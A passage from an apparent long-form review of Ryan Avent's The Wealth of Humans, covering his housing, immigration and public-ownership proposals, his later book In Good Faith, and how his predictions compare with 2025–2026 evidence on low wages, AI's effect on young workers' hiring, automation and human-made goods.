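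### Public spending, housing and immigration

Avent's other proposals in that interview were conventional: stronger demand, and public investment in infrastructure, basic research and industries that create good jobs. Such spending would offset the weak demand that inequality causes, a problem the Earthbound Report thought the book explained particularly well. Work's New Age found the call for more government spending especially insightful. Ethics and Culture was less enthusiastic and attributed it to Avent's Keynesian assumptions. In its list of the book's remedies, Interweave Consulting adds that governments' existing large debts are an obstacle.

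Avent also liked the idea of public ownership. He compared new technology to an oil discovery, which a country might put into a sovereign wealth fund for everyone's benefit. This would deal directly with the problem of social capital, because the public would hold some of the shares. But he asked who would count as an owner. If only citizens did, immigrant workers would be second-class, but if everyone did, citizens would have a reason to keep immigrants out.

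His most practical proposal concerns housing. Productive people gather in cities such as London and San Francisco, and landowners there collect much of the gain through rents and prices. He told Bedell that anyone lucky enough to have bought a home in central London in 1980 has received a huge amount of wealth that other people created. He wanted cities to tax land or allow far more building. According to Fox, the book argues that cities don't do this because the benefits of new housing would be spread across the whole city, while the neighbors would bear the drawbacks. The Earthbound Report found few other solutions in the book but singled this one out. More building would let displaced workers move to where plumbers and electricians earn good money. It would also increase competition for that work, so part of the benefit would come from cheaper homes rather than higher wages.

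Avent extends his argument about cities to migration between countries. Educated workers from poor countries become more productive when they move to rich ones. He takes this as a sign that their home countries lack social capital more than they lack skills or factories. He considers moving people to rich societies the best anti-poverty program, and easier than building social capital in the poorest places. Interweave Consulting described his proposal as open borders, but in the extract Avent writes that rich societies cannot be expected to open their borders "heedlessly" while no other country does so and the number of potential migrants far exceeds their own populations. Work's New Age, which supported the policy, took it to mean admitting people for jobs that lack workers, especially in elder care.

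Malesic objected that many of the world's poor cannot move to rich cities or would not want to, so the approach "still excludes too many". Avent's own caution supports this objection, because if potential migrants far outnumber the residents of rich countries, most will stay where they are under any policy voters are likely to accept. The Earthbound Report likewise found little hope in the book for poorer countries.

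The proposals are also in tension with one another. Avent writes in the essay that the better a country becomes at sharing its social wealth, the more pressure its members feel to keep others out. According to Fox, the book's example is Scandinavia, where generous welfare states attract immigrants and the cost of supporting them strains the system. In the extract, Avent proposes changing where redistribution happens so that newcomers no longer threaten anyone's share, but he does not explain which institution would do it.

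### Who would bring the change about

Weldon objected in Prospect that unsustainable situations can last for a very long time. Avent convinced him that the status quo could not hold, but not that anything in particular would replace it. Avent's answer in the interviews again relies on the industrial revolution. He told Bedell that he expected the next reforms, like those that produced the welfare state, to come slowly and probably in response to crisis. He told Social Europe that problems must become well established before they produce interest groups strong enough to change policy.

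That is a reasonable account of the 19th century, but it does not fully answer Weldon. The workers who won those reforms could stop production by striking, and Avent argues that a labor glut and automation are taking that power away. Workers can still vote, but in 2016 he already saw many voters turning to politicians who promised to exclude outsiders.

Work's New Age found the closing appeal to generosity vague. Interweave Consulting's reviewer expected the part of the book containing it to disappoint readers most, because it came down to hoping that humanity would muddle through. The extract gives the appeal some content by defining generosity as treating every human being as a possible member of one's society and extending its wealth to as many of them as possible. The critics still have a point, because Avent offers human sympathy as the motive and admits that people can feel it just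 as strongly for their own group alone.

The Earthbound Report found only one passing mention of climate change in the book, and thought this a shame because climate change is a second strong reason to abandon business as usual. Climate change also bears on Avent's proposals, since new housing and infrastructure could raise or lower emissions depending on what governments build.

### From company culture to *In Good Faith*

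Avent's next book, *In Good Faith: How the Nature of Belief Shapes the Fate of Societies* (Yale University Press, 2026), grew out of the chapter on company culture, a subject VerBruggen had hoped never to read about again. Avent explained the book's origins in a podcast with Lindsey (2026), *Modern faith with Ryan Avent*. While working on that chapter, he had concluded that employees carry a kind of code for what it means to belong to their organization. They follow it because they want to, and good collective results come partly from that. He then realized that the idea applied well beyond business.

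Avent said that for most of his career he had thought that only unserious people explained things by culture, and that governments could fix social problems by adjusting incentives. In the new book, he calls this outlook the "Modern Faith", the belief that a well-designed system will work however its members behave. He now argues that markets and democracies depend on people who feel obliged to do right by one another, and that this sense of obligation has weakened. This argument provides a theory for the appeal to generosity, which the 2016 book made without one.

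Brink Lindsey, the host, doubted that many people outside policy circles hold the Modern Faith. He thought the larger change was that people rely less than they once did on family and neighbors to get through daily life. Avent accepted much of this and conceded that the book probably makes its explanation sound like the only one. He said societies need new stories to connect people with the past and the future, and that he wished he had a clear idea of the right one.

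## How the predictions compare with events up to 2026

In a June 2026 interview with The Overhead Wire, Avent called *The Wealth of Humans* "a little before its time" and wished it were coming out now. He summed it up as a book about robots taking the jobs, which is looser than the argument he made in 2016 and 2017. That argument covers several decades, so only some of it can be tested after ten years. Wages are the fairest test, because Avent called low pay "the real short-run challenge" in a 2017 interview with Social Europe.

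### Low pay more than mass unemployment

Avent expected displaced workers to find jobs, but at very low pay. US unemployment has indeed stayed low, at 4.4% in December 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. But the 10th-percentile hourly wage, which a tenth of workers earn less than, rose 15.0% after inflation between 2019 and 2025, about twice as much as the 90th-percentile wage.

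| US hourly wage after inflation | 1979 to 2016 | 2016 to 2025 | 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | +6% | +21% | −0.3% |
| 50th percentile (median) | +16% | +12% | +0.8% |
| 90th percentile | +46% | +12% | +0.4% |

Avent published *The Wealth of Humans* just as a long slump in low-wage workers' pay was ending. The 10th-percentile wage was below its 1979 level for most of the period from 1979 to 2014. Most of the decline came early, with the wage already down 16% by 1985. This supports Krugman's point that the decline began before most of the technology and trade that Avent blames for it.

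Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, traced the wage gains after the pandemic to competition among employers. Workers were scarce, and young people without college degrees became quicker to leave for better pay. Those who changed employers got most of the raises. Autor and colleagues estimated that fast wage growth at the bottom offset about a third of the previous four decades' rise in the wage gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

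The rise in the lowest wages supports Avent's account of how pay is set and counts against his forecast. He argued that pay depends on how easily employers can replace workers, and pay rose when replacing them became difficult. But if a few years of strong hiring could raise the lowest wages this much, either the glut of workers was smaller than he thought or weak demand for workers had caused much of the damage he attributed to technology.

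Dube, in *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, found that low-wage workers still had most of their relative gains in November 2025, and that adjusting for age, education and gender made the pattern stronger. However, wage growth for the lowest-paid workers stopped that year. Fortune (2025) reported that raises for people who switched jobs had shrunk from 20% in 2022 to 7% in July 2025. EPI blamed the weaker job market on tariffs, deportations and federal layoffs. Roh and Wilmers (2026), in *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures*, found that pay had risen in low-wage jobs but the structures of inequality persisted, so the gains may be fragile.

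AI could still produce the glut later, and several researchers have looked for early signs among young workers. One of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, endorsed Avent's book. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers to track employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how far large language models could take over their tasks.

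Between 2022 and 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. This left young employment in the exposed jobs about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose about 6%. The decline among young workers came mostly from firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

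The 19% is a comparison, and the researchers do not present it as AI's effect. When they took account of how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. Education may be a separate cause of the gap, or AI may do more harm in occupations with many graduates because language models are best at knowledge that people learn from books. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also only 2 points in national survey data, compared with 13 in the payroll records.

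Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring. Their Banque de France post of October 2026, *Generative AI*, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

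The evidence is weaker still in Canada. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study that found young people were struggling to get jobs, but not necessarily because of AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

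These findings mostly concern hiring and employment, while Avent's claim concerns pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries had followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits showed no obvious relationship with exposure. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares and tips, and wages can take years to adjust. TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, found that young people's wages in the United States and Canada are growing faster in jobs that AI complements than in other jobs.

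Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs would miss part of what Avent describes. If people shut out of one occupation crowded into others, they would also push down pay in the less exposed jobs used for comparison. The ADP sample underrepresents retail and food service, where many of those people might go. To test his claim properly, researchers would have to track what people who missed out on exposed jobs earned instead.

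So far, Avent has been right that America would avoid mass unemployment and wrong about whether low-end pay would rise or fall. Nine years is long enough to judge a claim about the short run, but it is too early to judge AI's effect on jobs. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect on employment, partly because firms have adopted AI only modestly.

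### Cheap labor and slow automation

Avent also argued that cheap labor discourages firms from automating and so holds back productivity. Low-end wages stagnated for decades before 2015, long enough for this effect to appear, yet productivity still grew. EPI calculates that the 10th-percentile wage would have been $21.04 in 2025, instead of $14.56, if it had kept up with productivity since 1979. That implies that output per hour rose by about 86%, or 1.4% a year. Cheap labor may have slowed this growth but did not come close to stopping it, which is consistent with Noah Smith's reply to Avent.

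The rise in low-end wages after 2019 should have encouraged firms to buy labor-saving equipment, by making machines cheaper relative to workers. To test whether it did, economists would need to compare industries where labor became much more expensive with industries where it did not, and check whether the first group bought more of this equipment. Faster national productivity growth would not prove the effect, because AI or strong demand could also cause it.

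The spread of generative AI only partly fits Avent's argument. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that 37% of workers with a bachelor's degree or more had used generative AI in the past year, compared with 7% of those with a high school education or less. Under Avent's theory, employers should automate expensive labor first. But graduates also do more of the reading and writing that language models are good at, so the pattern would probably look much the same even if wages had no influence.

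The cost of adoption has also changed. In a January 2026 interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, the economist David Autor said that at least half of workers were already using AI at work, many without their employer's knowledge. Low wages are much less of a barrier to adoption if employees can start using a tool before their employer has bought anything.

Avent's other explanation for slow productivity has held up better. He said firms would need a long time to reorganize around new technology, and French firms seem to be at that stage. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey, conducted between February and April 2026, of about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees. About two-thirds used generative AI, ranging from 64% of the smallest firms to 83% of those with 1,000 or more employees. They used it mainly in support functions, and only 31% of users had already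 seen productivity gains. The survey excluded wholesale and retail trade, so it provides little evidence about the cashiers and shelf stackers in Avent's own examples.

The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. According to Genre and Parpais, the firms did not expect to cut their prices significantly. Their pricing plans matter for the lump-of-labor debate because the standard reply to Avent relies on automation making goods cheaper. If prices stay the same, more of the gain will go to the firms' owners at first, and new jobs will depend on how those owners spend or invest it.

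Firms might also keep workers for reasons other than low wages. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making to improve its margins, then decided this was a mistake. Its chief executive said more customers were staying because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. The company is now rolling back automation and hiring more baristas per store. On this account, Starbucks kept its baristas because customers liked having them there, whereas Avent might have predicted that it would keep them because their wages were low.

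### Which jobs are exposed

Avent told Social Europe that automation would spread to new kinds of work, including truck and taxi driving, which employ millions of people in America and Europe. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell writes that many people already prefer a ride with Waymo, which operates such taxis, to one with Uber. This shows that the technology works well enough to compete, but not what has happened to drivers' pay, which Avent expected to suffer before most of the jobs went. The studies of young workers don't cover this either, because their exposure ratings concern language models rather than self-driving vehicles.

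He anticipated AI's effect on office work less well. In 2017 he gave "computer engineer" as an example of a good job beyond a displaced truck driver's reach. He suggested plumbing instead, which still looks like sound advice. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues name software engineering and customer service as the entry-level fields that have caused most concern. They report that AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. Models have improved a great deal since. Avent did foresee the use of AI in customer service.

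Young software developers, at least those with jobs, have not ended up with low pay. After ChatGPT appeared, their base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers, though the difference has since narrowed. This may only be because firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would increase average pay even if no individual's pay rose.

Avent made his most specific forecast about journalism, his own profession. He told Social Europe that journalists who tell stories exceptionally well and have rare fact-gathering skills would be "okay for at least the next 30, 40 years". He thought that people who write routine beat stories and financial reports were very vulnerable to automation and to cost-cutting by publishers. He was especially worried about young people trying to enter the field, who already needed a lot of personal wealth to attempt the career.

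The forecast for the best journalists runs to at least 2047, so it is too early to call it wrong. But language models now write fluently on almost any subject, so a forecast that relied on good prose being hard to automate would look poor. The part of the forecast about gathering facts is stronger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Employment has grown more slowly for young people in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Persuading a reluctant source to talk takes tacit knowledge, unlike writing up a company's quarterly results, which is close to codified work.

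Avent's worry about beginners has therefore turned out to apply well beyond journalism. It also complicates his optimism about the best journalists, because they learn their craft by doing junior work. If publishers automate routine stories, they may have fewer experienced reporters in 20 years.

There is still little evidence of how AI has affected writers' jobs. In *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence across selected cultural industries in Canada*, Mehdi, Allen and colleagues found that jobs in the cultural industries they studied have more potential than others to benefit from AI as a tool. Employment in some of these industries has grown relatively slowly since late 2022, but the researchers could not say how much of that was due to AI.

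A job's exposure to automation does not alone determine whether its pay will fall. Work by Autor and Neil Thompson, summarized by Imas, shows that the effect also depends on which parts of the job are automated. Accounting software took over the simple parts of bookkeeping, which left fewer clerks doing more specialized work for higher wages. Inventory systems took over the difficult parts of warehouse work, which opened the job to more people and lowered its pay. Avent's prediction that pay would fall fits warehouse work but not bookkeeping.

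Autor shares Avent's concern about displaced workers but disagrees that there is a glut of labor. In the interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, he said, "we're running out of workers." He worries that people can lose the value of skills they spent years acquiring and are unlikely to retrain for a very different profession in mid-career. Such workers could end up in low-paid jobs even in a country short of labor.

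### Human-made goods as a refuge

Avent thought that artisans could earn a secure living from work whose low productivity is part of its appeal, but that too few customers could afford what they made. Imas, who does not mention Avent, is more hopeful about the number of customers. He argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more of their money on things they value partly because a person provides them. He calls this the relational sector, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as crafts.

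The argument starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. People could eat only so much, so as food got cheaper they spent the savings elsewhere. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75% of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. He adds that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio is much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

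Imas also has experimental evidence that people value exclusivity. In one study, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that randomly chosen others could not have it. In another, people bid for art prints, and making a print the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44% but of AI-generated work by only 21%, apparently because buyers felt that a machine could always make another.

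This helps to explain why Avent's cheesemaker can charge so much. It is weaker evidence about nursing and childcare, which could employ many more people, because patients and parents do not obviously want others to go without care. Imas estimates that the broader group of relational industries employs nearly 50 million people in the United States, which is a serious answer to Avent's doubt about the number of such jobs. He says less about pay. Growing demand would raise wages in care work only if it outpaced the supply of people displaced from other jobs.

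Trammell asks whether demand for human work could keep up labor's share of income once machines can do everything else. He begins with a simple case in which it would. Suppose people get satisfaction *u* from an amount *K* of machine-made goods and an amount *L* of human work:

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one. But the supply of human work is limited, while machines keep multiplying and each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before. Because prices depend on the value of the last unit, people with even a mild taste for human work end up spending most of their money on it. If *L* stays at 1, the share they spend on human work rises from 9% when *K* is 1 to 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10.

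Trammell does not expect this to happen. Natural resources, beaches and historical artifacts will stay scarce along with human work, and governments and businesses will keep competing over weapons, lawsuits and marketing however much they already have. People's time is also limited, so if machines provide far better entertainment, people may skip a concert even when the ticket is free.

Trammell concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labor's share without reversing it, mainly because inventors keep creating new things to buy. Nobody else can make Coca-Cola Original, yet its share of US soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies developed so many alternatives. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the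 rest of their money on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones instead.

The economists Imas and Trammell disagree less than they appear to. Imas says that labor's share may shrink, and claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy. Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. This is a good argument about musicians but a weaker one about teachers and nurses, who account for far more of the spending Imas has in mind. Trammell's better point is that the spending habits of today's rich are a poor guide to the future, because future consumers will be able to buy things that do not yet exist.

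For Avent's purposes, Imas's evidence is more relevant to the next few decades and Trammell's argument to the distant future in which machines do nearly everything. Even then, Trammell thinks wages could rise while labor's share approaches zero, if the economy grows fast enough. He also warns that labor's share could stay high only because a few top entertainers earn enormous sums, which would leave most workers no better off. Avent saw the same limit in artisanal cheese.
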